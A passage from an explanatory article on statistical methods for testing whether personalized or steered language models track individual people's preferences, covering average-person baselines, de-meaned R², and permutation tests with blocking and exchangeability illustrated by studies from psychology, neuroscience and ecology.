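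They then computed the baseline for four public datasets: Peng and colleagues' studies, Toubia and colleagues' survey, a 2016 American election survey, and a collection of 210 social science experiments. For each, they scored the model that the original researchers had built. They also subtracted each question's average human answer from both the answers and the predictions, and squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result, which they call the de-meaned R², is 0 for a model whose predictions have no linear relation to people's deviations and 100 percent for perfect predictions.

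| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies (GPT-4.1) | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Toubia and colleagues' survey (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Election survey (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| Social science experiments (fine-tuned Qwen2.5) | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The average did better in every dataset, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. It also did better when Ahn and colleagues computed correlations across each person's items for 1,567 participants in the 19 studies. A participant's answers correlated at 0.415 with the average of everyone else's answers and at 0.350 with the model's predictions.

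Yet the model's predictions did contain information about individuals, since the 4.44 percent for the 19 studies fell to at most 0.036 percent in the reassignment test. A result can therefore pass that test and still do worse than the average, as the noisy output in the worked example did.

The model lost because its small advantage on deviations could not make up for its errors on the averages. Across questions, its average prediction differed from the average human answer by 8.6 points. A developer could correct this by starting from the human average and adding a scaled-down version of the model's personal adjustments. With a de-meaned R² of 4.44 percent, the best scaling would reduce the squared error by 4.44 percent and the typical error by about 2.2 percent. The average-person baseline is off by about 23 points in this dataset, so the model's tracking of individuals, though real, would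 reduce the typical error by only roughly half a point.

On the 19 studies, Ahn and colleagues also scored predictions from GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models, the newest of them Gemini 3 Pro, and found a de-meaned R² between 2.19 and 3.44 percent. They did not test models released since then, which could score higher. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a model that predicted everyone's deviations backwards would get a high de-meaned R². An analyst should therefore report the unsquared correlation as well.

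### How much of a deviation is predictable

A model may predict few deviations because it misses real preferences or because people answer inconsistently. Toubia and colleagues' repeated questions can separate these two explanations. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations recurred when people answered again, and that the other 38.8 percent was noise. This makes 61.2 percent the retest ceiling for de-meaned R². The twins reached 5.28 percent, about 9 percent of that ceiling.

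Of the recurring 61.2 points, 6.4 came from general tendencies and 54.8 from reactions to particular questions. The model recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the reactions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the reactions, so these are stable enough to predict, at least with the right data.

The recovery also varied greatly between topics. On ten questions about which policies a person supported, the model's predictions accounted for 13.4 percent of the variance in deviations through particular reactions. On 29 questions about neither policy nor public opinion, the figure was 0.4 percent, even though people's particular reactions were nearly as stable there. The descriptions included party and ideology, which may explain the difference. Ahn and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data whether the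 descriptions lacked the relevant information on other topics or the model failed to use it. A developer who tested only political questions would overestimate how well the model follows a person in general.

For each question, Ahn and colleagues also fitted a simpler model to the same survey records, using ridge regression (linear regression that keeps its coefficients small) to predict how each person's answer deviated from the average. It reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35 percent on Toubia and colleagues' survey and 9.00 percent on the 19 studies, compared with the language model's 5.28 and 4.44 percent. The comparison is uneven, because the regression was trained on other participants' answers to each question and the language model was not. But it does show that the records contained more information about individuals than the language model extracted.

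Demographic details that many people share, such as age, income and party, were enough to reach about half of the model's de-meaned R² in the 19 studies. De-meaned R² was 0.10 percent with no information about the person, 2.19 percent with demographic details and 4.44 percent with the full record.

Varied outputs don't show that a model tracks individuals, either. Peng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, this raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but lowered its recovery of particular reactions from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. The model's answers varied between people about as much as real answers do, but it assigned the differences to the wrong people more often than before.

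### High correlations across items, low ones across people

A study's apparent result can depend on which correlation it uses. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds for several newer models on Toubia and colleagues' data. Correlations across each person's items were medium to large and well above those from random answers. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were within the range for random answers.

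Zhang and Ma found the same gap when the models predicted answers to a personality questionnaire. Profile correlations exceeded item-level correlations at every level of personal information, even when the prompt contained only demographic details or only the task. A profile correlation that is high and beats random answers is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks individuals, because random answers don't reflect the average answer to each item.

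Correlations across people are also low in other studies. Ahn and colleagues cite one from 2026 with a median of 0.028 and another with means between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on how the person was described. Peng and colleagues point out that the study behind the 85 percent figure reported higher correlations than they did, but computed them across questions for each participant. The two sets of correlations are therefore not comparable, and the difference between them is not evidence that interviews make better twins than surveys.

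### Computing the baseline

In the concert example, each average included the rating it was supposed to predict. This makes the baseline too high, especially when there are few people. A leave-one-out mean avoids the problem by averaging everyone's ratings except the target's.

In the earlier worked example, the shared part has variance 3 and each person's individual part has variance 1. With five people, the mean of all five has a variance of 3 + 1/5 = 3.2 and the same covariance with the target's profile, so the correlation is 3.2/(2√3.2) = 0.89. The mean of the other four has a covariance of 3 and a variance of 3 + 1/4 = 3.25, so the correlation is 3/(2√3.25) = 0.83. This is lower than the shared part's own correlation of 0.87 because the individual parts of four people don't fully cancel.

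| Number of people | Mean including the target | Leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.832 |
| 20 | 0.873 | 0.859 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 0.865 |

With five people, an output that scores 0.85 does better than the leave-one-out mean but worse than the mean that includes the target. With 100 people, it hardly matters which mean is used. In a small sample, a model may score slightly above the leave-one-out mean only because it has a better estimate of what most people like.

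Ahn and colleagues used a variant that is quicker to compute. They divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the averages of the other four. For the experiments, they computed the averages separately for each condition, so the baseline reflected the version of the question a participant had seen.

Leave-one-out means can also create false correlations. For the pop concert, they are 75 for Ana, 80 for Ben and 85 for Carla, because removing a high rating lowers the mean of the rest. Their correlation with the actual ratings is −1, which would become a perfect score if squared. A second error arises when an analyst subtracts leave-one-out means from the predictions to calculate deviations. A model that predicts 80 for everyone then has predicted deviations of 5, 0 and −5, which correlate perfectly with the actual deviations of 15, 0 and −15. With many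 people, these artefacts are tiny, but they can still dominate the correlation if a model's predictions barely vary. The remedy is to use leave-one-out means only as predictions, and to subtract the same average from everyone when calculating deviations.

The best single prediction also depends on which match score is used. The mean minimizes squared error, the median minimizes absolute error, and the most common answer maximizes exact matches. If 70 percent of people answer yes to a question, coded as 1, and the rest answer no, coded as 0, predicting the mean of 0.7 for everyone gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while predicting the median of 1 gives 0.30. A model may therefore have a lower absolute error than the mean but a higher one than the median.

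A random draw from the population's answers is a much weaker baseline than any of these. Di Cursi and colleagues used one as their main comparison, alongside the population mean and the midpoint of the scale. For normally distributed scores, predicting the mean gives an average absolute error of 0.80 standard deviations, while a random draw gives 1.13, because the draw adds its own variation to the person's. On openness, GPT-4 had an error of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the random draw, but two smaller models had errors of 0.47 without seeing any of the user's posts. Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that a low average error does not establish personalization.

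Two users of an AI assistant rarely judge the same pair of replies, so there may be no other answers to average. A developer can instead fit one reward model to other users' choices and use it to predict the target user's. In Eldagla and colleagues' formula, this means setting the personal term δ_u to zero. The shared model should have the same features and as much training data as the personal one. Otherwise, the personal model may predict better just because it is a better reward model in general. The developer must then test both models on choices that neither was trained on.

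### Is the baseline fair?

The average-person baseline requires human answers to the same questions that the simulation is supposed to answer. Jia, Sharma and colleagues excluded it for this reason from *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). They wanted to know whether simulations could stand in for a survey that nobody has conducted yet. No majority answer is available in that case, so they regard such comparisons as "oracle references" rather than usable baselines. Their baseline was a language model given the question but no information about the respondent.

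Without personal information, the model matched 47.8 percent of answers from a Dutch panel. With it, three models matched between 48.6 and 53.6 percent, depending on the model and the type of information. This comparison shows whether adding the information improves on an unsteered model, but not whether the improvement is specific to each person. The added details might have moved the model's answers towards what Dutch people typically say, which would raise the match rate for nearly everyone.

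Their other results make this a serious possibility. The simulations did best on questions that most people answered alike and for respondents who tended to give common answers. For those respondents on those questions, one of the best configurations had an F1 score, a measure of correct classification, of about 0.75. Its score fell as questions became more divisive and respondents more unusual. The average-person baseline would show the same pattern. Jia and colleagues advise the most caution when using simulations to predict individuals.

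Ahn and colleagues reply that the human answers exist in their datasets, so the comparison is possible, and that the average alone beats the simulations. For a claim about tracking, this is the stronger argument, because the baseline is used only to interpret a score and nobody needs to be able to deploy it. Jia and colleagues also used held-out human answers to score the simulations, and they could have calculated the averages from the same answers. The objection is stronger against the conclusion that a simulation is useless because it loses to the average, since a researcher with no human answers can't use the average but may still benefit from the simulation.

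Peng and colleagues estimated that the twins' average answer to a question was about as close to the population's as the average of ten real people, so asking a few dozen people will usually give a better estimate of the average than the twins do. To tell people apart as well as the twins did, as measured by the correlation across people, a conventional machine-learning model needed training answers from about 180 participants. The twins' advantage over a small survey was therefore in predicting how individuals differ from the average, even though they did so weakly.

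The objection does not apply to every simulation. The fine-tuned model for the social science experiments had already learned from people's answers in 170 of the 210 studies. In one version, its average predictions correlated with the human averages at 0.905 on those studies and at 0.496 on the 40 it had not seen. On the 170 studies, the average-person baseline uses no information that the model lacked. Developers of AI assistants are usually in a similar position, because they have many other users' choices before a new user arrives. They can easily give everyone the popular reply, so for them the average-person baseline is a real alternative to personalization.

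## Testing by reassigning outputs among people

A model can score below the average-person baseline and still track individuals. An analyst can test for tracking separately by reassigning the outputs among people and checking whether the match score falls. The result depends on which outputs the analyst allows to be swapped.

### A test with three people

Suppose a developer steers a model for Ana, Ben and Carla, and scores every output against every person's preference profile.

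| Output made for | Score with Ana | Score with Ben | Score with Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Carla | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The matched pairs, on the diagonal, average 0.88, and the six mismatched pairs average 0.82. To find out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, the analyst lists every way of assigning the outputs to the people, one each.

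| Ana gets the output for | Ben gets the output for | Carla gets the output for | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Carla | 0.880 |
| Ben | Ana | Carla | 0.850 |
| Ana | Carla | Ben | 0.843 |
| Carla | Ben | Ana | 0.823 |
| Ben | Carla | Ana | 0.823 |
| Carla | Ana | Ben | 0.813 |

If the outputs had no connection to particular people, the true arrangement would be equally likely to take any place in this ranking, so it would come first one time in six. The p-value, which is the probability of a score at least this high under the null, is therefore 1/6, or 0.17. It would be the same even if every matched pair scored 1 and every mismatched pair scored 0, because there are only six arrangements.

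Three of the rearrangements leave one person with their own output. They belong in the test because they are as likely as the others under the null. But they raise the average of the six arrangements to 0.84, so the mismatched mean of 0.82 is the better baseline for measuring the gap.

### Why the observed arrangement counts

Ten people have more than 3.6 million possible arrangements, so analysts usually draw a random sample of them and compute

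p = (1 + number of random reassignments that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random reassignments)

The added ones count the true arrangement. Without them, the p-value would be zero whenever the true arrangement scored higher than all 1,000 random reassignments, implying that chance could never produce such a result. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that this is wrong because, under the null, the true arrangement and the 1,000 random ones are 1,001 draws of the same kind, so the true one ranks first with probability 1/1,001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and conditions under which counting the true arrangement makes the test exact, meaning that its false positive rate equals the chosen threshold.

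For a single test with many reassignments, the error from leaving the ones out of the p-value formula is small. At a threshold of 5 percent, Phipson and Smyth's formula gives a false positive rate of 5.1 percent with 1,000 reassignments, but 9.5 percent with 20. The error is serious when there are many tests. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if none has any effect. Corrections for multiple testing multiply small p-values by a large number, but a p-value of zero stays zero. A developer who runs a separate test for each of thousands of steering vectors would have the same problem.

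The words "at least" in the formula also matter, because they mean that ties count. A thousand random reassignments of three people include the true arrangement about 167 times. If the analyst counts these ties, p is about 168/1,001, or 0.17, as it should be, but if the analyst counts only higher scores, p is 1/1,001. This mistake can go unnoticed in software when rounding causes two equal sums to differ in the last digit.

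### The number of people limits the p-value

Drawing more random reassignments cannot push a p-value below the limit that the number of people sets.

| People | Possible arrangements | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.0000003 |

With five people, p cannot fall below 1/120. That is low enough for a single test at the 5 percent level, but not for one of 20 tests under a standard correction, which requires p to be at most 0.0025. Asking the five people more questions makes the scores more precise, so a model that tracks their individual preferences is more likely to reach the minimum p, but it doesn't lower that minimum.

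When a test includes many people, the p-value can be tiny even if the tracking is weak. In Ahn and colleagues' reassignment test, for example, it was 1/10,001. An analyst should therefore report both the p-value and the gap between matched and mismatched pairs.

### From random couples to full reassignment

Psychologists compared real pairs with random ones long before anyone steered a language model. *Understanding and Similarity in Marriage* (Corsini, 1956) compared married couples with randomly paired men and women to allow for the answers that most people share. Researchers still use this design. *An exploratory study of perceived and actual similarity* compared 30 pairs of friends among Japanese students with 30 random pairs. The average difference in attitudes to breaking the law was 0.10 for friends and 0.21 for random pairs, but the average difference in extraversion was 0.18 for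 both groups.

A single set of random pairs can be unrepresentative, especially if the analyst draws a stranger separately for each output and the same stranger comes up twice. Suppose a model gives everyone the same output, which scores 0.90 with Ana, 0.80 with Ben and 0.70 with Carla. The matched mean is 0.80. If the analyst scores Ana's and Ben's outputs against Carla, and Carla's against Ben, the mismatched mean is 0.73. The gap of 0.07 arises only because Carla, whose score is the lowest, appears twice among the strangers and Ana never does, but it could be mistaken for tracking.

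Full reassignment avoids this. The score of output *i* with person *j* can be written as

s_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij

Here m is the overall mean, a_i is how much better output *i* suits people in general, b_j is how easy person *j* is to match, and c_ij is the particular fit between the two. Every arrangement uses each output once and each person once, so the a's and b's always add up to the same total, and only the c's can make one arrangement score higher than another. In the three-person table, Carla's scores average 0.82 and the other two people's scores average 0.85. Adding 0.10 to all of Carla's scores would raise every arrangement's mean score by 0.033 and leave the gap and the p-value unchanged.

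The cancellation works only if the effects add, and sometimes they multiply. For example, heavy users might supply more data and therefore get better-written outputs, and they might also react more strongly to good writing. Suppose two outputs have quality 1 and 2, two users have sensitivity 1 and 2, and the score is the product of quality and sensitivity. The true arrangement then totals 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the swapped one totals 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the true arrangement scores higher even though both users want the same thing. To rule this out, the analyst can restrict reassignment to people who supplied similar amounts of data.

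### When people are not interchangeable

The heavy users are one example of reshuffled units that are not exchangeable, meaning that some orders are more probable than others even under the null. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) recommend using only rearrangements that preserve the dependence between observations.

Shuffling single answers instead of whole people breaks the dependence among each person's answers. Suppose 20 people answer 100 questions each. In an extreme case, each person's actual and predicted deviations consist only of a general tendency to rate high or low, and the actual and predicted tendencies are unrelated. The correlation over all 2,000 answers is then a correlation over 20 people, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 under the null. Shuffling the 2,000 answers separately produces a null with a standard deviation of only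 0.022. A chance correlation of 0.20, which is unremarkable for 20 people, lies nine standard deviations above that null's mean. Moving each person's answers as a unit gives the correct null.

Winkler and colleagues measured a milder version of this error in simulated data on nine families of four, each with a pair of identical twins. When relatives strongly resembled each other in both variables being compared, free shuffling produced about 10 percent false positives at a nominal 5 percent level, while shuffling that preserved the family structure produced 5 percent. Free shuffling also produced 5 percent when relatives resembled each other in only one variable. Tracking data usually have dependence in both variables, since one person's answers are related to each other and so are the outputs a model produces from that person's data.

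The same effect occurred in brain scans from about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, four small regions of the brain's surface appeared to be associated with height, weight or body mass index, but none remained significant when the shuffling was restricted to preserve family structure.

The same applies to repeated measurements. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes shuffling related observations within a block from exchanging whole blocks while keeping the order within each. If four users have five sessions each, each user's five outputs form a block and should move to another user together. This allows only 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.042. An analyst who treated the 20 outputs as independent would have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements and could report a far smaller p-value from the same data.

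An analyst can swap whole blocks only if they have the same size and structure, so a user with five sessions cannot be swapped with a user who has two. Averaging each user's sessions into one score doesn't solve this, because an average of two sessions is noisier than an average of five, and Winkler and colleagues rule out exchanging observations with different variances. The analyst can either use the same number of sessions for everyone or swap only among users who have the same number.

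#### Different items

Swapping finished replies gives misleading results when people asked different questions. If Ana asked about tax and Ben about gardening, Ben will dislike Ana's reply whatever the writing style, and an unsteered model will appear to track both people's preferences. The developer should instead reassign the information used for steering. The model then answers Ben's question twice, once with Ben's history and once with Ana's, and the developer scores both replies using Ben's profile. If Ben's questions are harder to answer well than Ana's, that difference is part of b_j and cancels.

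Alternatively, the analyst can swap outputs only among people who saw the same items. *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, a study of whether people's brain activity synchronizes when they watch videos together, applied this restriction to its random pairs. The researchers grouped the real pairs by which videos they had seen and in what order, then formed 198 mismatched pairs within those groups. The mismatched partners had therefore seen the same videos in the same order, but not together.

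#### Unequal variances

Some studies compare two groups of people, such as users with a steered assistant and users with an ordinary one, by reshuffling the group labels. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that this test is exact only if the scores in the two groups have identical distributions under the null. Equal means are not enough. Let a share q of the people be in the first group, and let the two groups' scores have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and the same mean. In large samples, the difference between the group averages has a variance proportional to

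true variance: σ₁²/q + σ₂²/(1 − q)

variance under reshuffling: σ₁²/(1 − q) + σ₂²/q

Reshuffling in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size. Suppose 20 of 100 users have the steered assistant, which delights some and annoys others, so that their scores have a variance of 9, compared with 1 for everyone else. The difference in means then has a true variance of 0.4625, but a variance of only 0.1625 under reshuffling. If the true means are equal, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level will give a false positive about 25 percent of the time. If the 80 users have the larger variance instead, the false positive rate is only about 0.1 percent, and the test will miss many real differences.

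To fix this, Chung and Romano divide the difference by its estimated standard error and recompute both in every reshuffling. The test remains exact when the distributions are identical and becomes accurate in large samples when only the means are equal. In a simulation in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the corrected test rejected at about the right rate. Using groups of equal size also solves the problem for means, because the two formulas agree when q is one half.

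#### Tables of distances

A developer might also ask whether people with similar tastes get similar outputs. The Mantel test, which biologists have used since the 1960s, can test this. The analyst makes one table of the distances between every two people's profiles and another of the distances between their outputs, multiplies the corresponding distances and adds up the products. The analyst then reshuffles the people in one table and repeats the calculation. The test reshuffles people rather than distances because distances that involve the same person aren't independent. Fifty people have 1,225 distances between them, and each person is involved in 49.

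Even so, the test can fail badly. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables across a map, such as a genetic trait and a feature of the environment. The test performed well if the values at neighbouring sites were independent of each other. When both variables changed gradually across the map, its false positive rate, which should have been 5 percent, was 25 to 40 percent with 50 sites and up to 55 percent with 200. A common variant that controls for geographical distance did little better. With the real positions and elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon, it had a false positive rate of 27.5 percent.

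Two gradual patterns can easily correlate by chance, because each contains far fewer independent values than there are sites. Reshuffling scrambles one of them, and a scrambled pattern rarely correlates with anything, so the null is too narrow. Extra sites in the same area add little independent information, which probably explains why the larger sample did worse. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* (2015), Legendre and colleagues later defended the test for questions about distances themselves but recommended other methods for spatial data.

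People's tastes can also vary gradually across regions or networks of friends, and outputs can vary across the same regions because of language or local news. Using a table of match scores instead of the distances doesn't help, because reassigning outputs among people still breaks up these patterns.

### What a significant result proves

If the units are exchangeable and the true arrangement scores higher than nearly all others, the outputs depend on something about the people they were made for, but this may be only the group those people belong to. Suppose a model steers for five nurses and five lawyers using only their occupation. Each output scores 0.88 with anyone in the occupation it was made for and 0.80 with anyone else. Of the 3,628,800 arrangements, 5! × 5! = 14,400 assign every output to someone in the right occupation and score 0.88, as the true one does. The p-value is 14,400/3,628,800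 = 1/252, or 0.004, although each nurse's output suits the other four nurses just as well.

Reassigning outputs only among people with the same occupation gives 14,400 arrangements. All of them score 0.88, so p is 1 and the test gives no evidence that the steering tracks anything beyond occupation. If the outputs also reflected individual tastes, the true arrangement would score higher than the rest, and p could be as low as 1/14,400. The analyst could then claim that the steering tracks something that occupation does not capture, though it might still be age or native language. Restricting swaps to people who also share those traits would rule out these explanations too, but each restriction makes the groups smaller, and eventually no swaps are possible.

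Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018) show how much restricting the reassignment can change a conclusion. In *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, they correlated the job interests of German tenth graders with those of their parents in 1,624 families, and built 1,000 sets of random families for comparison. Men's and women's interests differ, so a random mother's profile correlates negatively with a random boy's. They therefore gave each daughter the parents of another daughter, and each son the parents of another son.

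They then considered that a son might resemble his mother only indirectly, because he takes after his father and his parents have similar interests. In a second test, they assigned each child a random mother who was about as similar to the real father as the real mother was, and matched random fathers to the real mother in the same way.

| Pair | Real, first test | Random, first test | Real, second test | Random, second test |
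|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and daughter | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Father and son | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Mother and son | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Father and daughter | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.13 |

In the first test, all four kinds of pair were significantly more similar than random ones. A researcher who compared the mother–son correlation of −0.02 with zero would have missed this, because zero is too high a baseline here. In the second test, the similarity between mothers and daughters and between fathers and sons hardly changed, but the mother–son and father–daughter results were no longer significant. The father–daughter correlation of −0.08 was just inside the range of −0.19 to −0.07 that contained 99 percent of the random sets. The second test is therefore good evidence that much of the similarity across the sexes is indirect, but weak evidence that all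 of it is.

Stricter shuffling can also miss real effects, because fewer arrangements remain and they differ less from the true one. Ten people in five pairs have only 32 arrangements within pairs, so p cannot fall below 0.031. Winkler and colleagues measured the loss of power in simulations where the restrictions were unnecessary. With 15 observations in blocks of three, shuffling within blocks lowered the chance of detecting an effect from 48 to 35 percent. For 518 people with a realistic mix of families, it fell only from 50 to 48 percent. A developer with hundreds of users can therefore shuffle within groups without losing much power, provided that the groups aren't tiny. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the scores, since someone could otherwise try many groupings and pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

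### Shuffling items while keeping the comparisons

A null can also keep an experiment's design and randomize something other than people. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked language models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each kind of item, they arranged about 200 items in a random circle and paired each with its two neighbours. They presented every pair in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, for about 20,000 comparisons per kind. Each model chose the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time.

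The researchers tested whether such a win rate could arise if a model had a hidden ranking of the numbers unrelated to their size. They shuffled the list of items 25,000 times and treated each shuffled list as a possible hidden ranking. For each one, they went through the same pairs, let the higher-ranked item win, and recorded how often the larger number won.

Keeping the pairs fixed preserves the number of comparisons that test each feature. Only 17 percent of the number pairs, about 34, could reveal a preference for palindromes such as 484. In three of the random rankings, palindromes won 38, 32 and 59 percent of these pairs, so a model's win rate of 60 percent would be weak evidence of a preference. Tossing a coin for each of the 20,000 answers would produce a much narrower null distribution, because it would treat 100 answers about the same pair as independent.

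Tossing one coin per pair would be better but would ignore the links between pairs. An item that ranks high tends to win both of its comparisons. Under a random ranking, an item beats both neighbours a third of the time, since each of the three items is equally likely to rank highest. With coin tosses, it would do so only a quarter of the time.

This null tests whether a model's choices are related to a feature, not whether the feature causes them. In ordinary pairs, multiples of 10 won between 37 and 52 percent of their comparisons. But when Blumer and colleagues compared numbers that were otherwise as similar as possible, being a multiple of 10 raised the win rate by 31 to 35 percent relative to a baseline of 0.5. The ordinary pairs didn't show this preference, perhaps because numbers that end in zero tend to have lower digit sums, and most of the models favoured higher sums.

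The null also does not test tracking, because the models were not choosing for anyone. A model that favored large numbers for every user would easily pass. A developer could test tracking with this design by steering the model for many users, keeping the pairs fixed, and reassigning each user's complete set of choices to another user.

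## When items fall into categories that most people rank alike

Shuffling items is an unreliable test of whether steering tracks one person's preferences when the items fall into categories, such as news, fiction and cooking. A developer with only three or four users might try it because there are too few ways to reassign outputs among people for a useful test. The developer correlates a steered model's scores for 200 items with one person's ratings, then shuffles the scores many times and counts how often the correlation is at least as high. But people largely agree on which categories they prefer, which raises every correlation between a model's scores and a person's ratings. Items from the same category also tend to get similar scores, so unrelated sets of scores correlate more strongly by chance than the number of items suggests.

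### How a shared ranking raises every score

Suppose half the items are benign tasks and half are harmful, and everyone rates the benign tasks two points higher on average. Within each category, each person's ratings have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with anyone else's. The gap puts each category's average one point above or below the overall average, which adds another 1 to the variance. Half of the total variance is then common to everyone, so any two people's ratings correlate at 0.50.

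The correlation also depends on the mix of items. With a gap of four points, two profiles correlate at 0.43 if 5 percent of the tasks are harmful and at 0.80 if half are. A developer could almost double a match score by adding harmful tasks to the test, without changing the steering. Scrambling the items sets the baseline too low, because it removes the shared ranking and centres the null on zero. The average-person baseline and mismatched pairs avoid this error because they keep the shared ranking.

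Categories can also make people with identical tastes look different. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computes a separate ranking of language models for each user of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. Suppose one model wins 80 percent of its comparisons on coding and 40 percent on poetry, whoever is voting. A user who asks about coding 90 percent of the time and poetry the rest will vote for it in 76 percent of its comparisons, while a user with the opposite mix will vote for it in 44 percent. The two users' rankings may differ even though they would agree about every reply. The study describes each user's mix of topics on a common scale, so an analyst can check how much of the difference between rankings comes from the topics.

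### Two hundred items that count as ten

Suppose 200 items fall into 10 categories of 20, and each of two unrelated profiles gives all the items in a category the same score. Each profile then contains only 10 independent values. The correlation of 10 unrelated pairs of values has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33. Freely shuffling the 200 items breaks up the categories and gives a standard deviation of 1/√199, or 0.07. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore less than one standard deviation above chance, but the free shuffle makes it look like about four.

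Adding more items from the same categories makes the error worse. With 2,000 items, free shuffling gives a standard deviation of 0.02, but the correct value is still 0.33.

Real profiles also vary within categories. Let n be the number of items and m the number in each category, and let ρ_x and ρ_y be the shares of the two profiles' variance that lie between categories. A correlation is an average of n products of standardized scores. Two products from the same category correlate at about ρ_xρ_y, and each product has m − 1 others in its category, so

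variance of the chance correlation ≈ [1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_y] / n

Dividing n by the bracket gives the number of independent items that would produce the same spread. The table applies this to 200 items in 10 categories when both profiles have the same share of variance between categories. The last column gives the approximate false positive rate if the analyst shuffles the items freely and uses a one-sided threshold of 5 percent.

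| Variance between categories | Equivalent independent items | Standard deviation of chance correlations | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 20% | 114 | 0.09 | 11% |
| 50% | 35 | 0.17 | 25% |
| 100% | 10 | 0.33 | 37% |

If only one profile varies between categories, the product ρ_xρ_y is zero and free shuffling gives the right spread. This is rare in steering data, because people and models both tend to give similar items similar scores. Subtracting each item's population average does not help, because deviations from the average also cluster by category. For example, someone who likes one jazz concert more than most people do will probably like the next one more too.

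### False positives from brain maps

Neuroscientists have met the same problem with atlases that record how active thousands of genes are in each area of the brain. To find which kinds of gene are related to, for example, the density of a type of cell, researchers correlate each gene's map with a map of that density. They average the correlations over a category of genes, such as those involved in learning, and compare the result with averages for randomly chosen genes. But genes in one category often have similar maps, so if one matches the cell map by chance, many of the others will too.

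Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, measured how often this produces false positives. They made 10,000 maps by giving each brain area a random number, so any significant result was a false positive. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the average gene category was significant for 1.5 percent of the maps in mice and 1.0 percent in humans. When they also scrambled each gene's data separately, which removed the similarity between genes, the rate was 0.002 percent. The similarity had therefore raised the rate 875-fold in mice and 582-fold in humans. The rates for the worst categories were 23 percent in mice and 25 percent in humans. Real brain maps tend to have similar values in neighbouring areas, and random maps with this property gave higher average rates, 2.8 percent in mice and 2.2 percent in humans.

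These false positives are hard to spot because they look plausible. Genes involved in brain function have especially similar maps, and the category "learning" was significant for 20 percent of the random mouse maps. In a survey of 76 published analyses, Fulcher and colleagues found that the categories with the highest false positive rates were also the ones researchers had most often reported as significant.

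The remedy is to compare the real map with random maps and leave the genes unchanged, so that genes in the same category stay as similar to each other as they were. In a reanalysis of 14 real maps of cell densities and brain connections, nine had significant categories when compared with random genes, one when compared with random maps, and none when the random maps also varied smoothly. The equivalent test for a steered model keeps the items as they are and swaps in other people's profiles.

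Random maps sometimes give a less cautious result than random genes. For a map of inhibitory cell density, random maps produced 149 significant categories, compared with 8 for random genes. Fulcher and colleagues explain that this map followed a broad pattern that many genes share, so randomly chosen genes matched it well too. Comparing with random genes tests whether a category matches the map better than other genes do, while comparing with random maps tests whether the category matches this map better than it would match others.

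### False positives from plant communities

To test whether an environment favours a trait, such as thick leaves, ecologists often average the trait over the plants at each site and correlate the averages with a feature of the environment, such as the date when the snow melts. Peres-Neto, Dray and ter Braak (2017) showed in *Linking trait variation to the environment* that this method finds far too many links when the environment determines where species grow but the trait plays no part in it. A species that thrives where snow melts late has the same traits at every such site, so the sites repeat the same few species, each with only one value of the trait.

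In a companion paper, *A critical issue in model-based inference for studying trait-based community assembly*, ter Braak, Peres-Neto and Dray (2017) tested a newer regression-based method. They simulated 30 species at 30 sites, where an unmeasured trait determined how each species responded to the environment and the measured trait was random. A test that resampled only the sites found a link in 41.7 percent of 1,000 datasets instead of the expected 5 percent. With 20 species and at least 10 traits, the rate was above 90 percent. The researchers then ran two permutation tests, one that shuffled sites and one that shuffled species, and used the larger p-value. This lowered the rate to 4.7 percent, although it reached 8 percent in a harder simulation.

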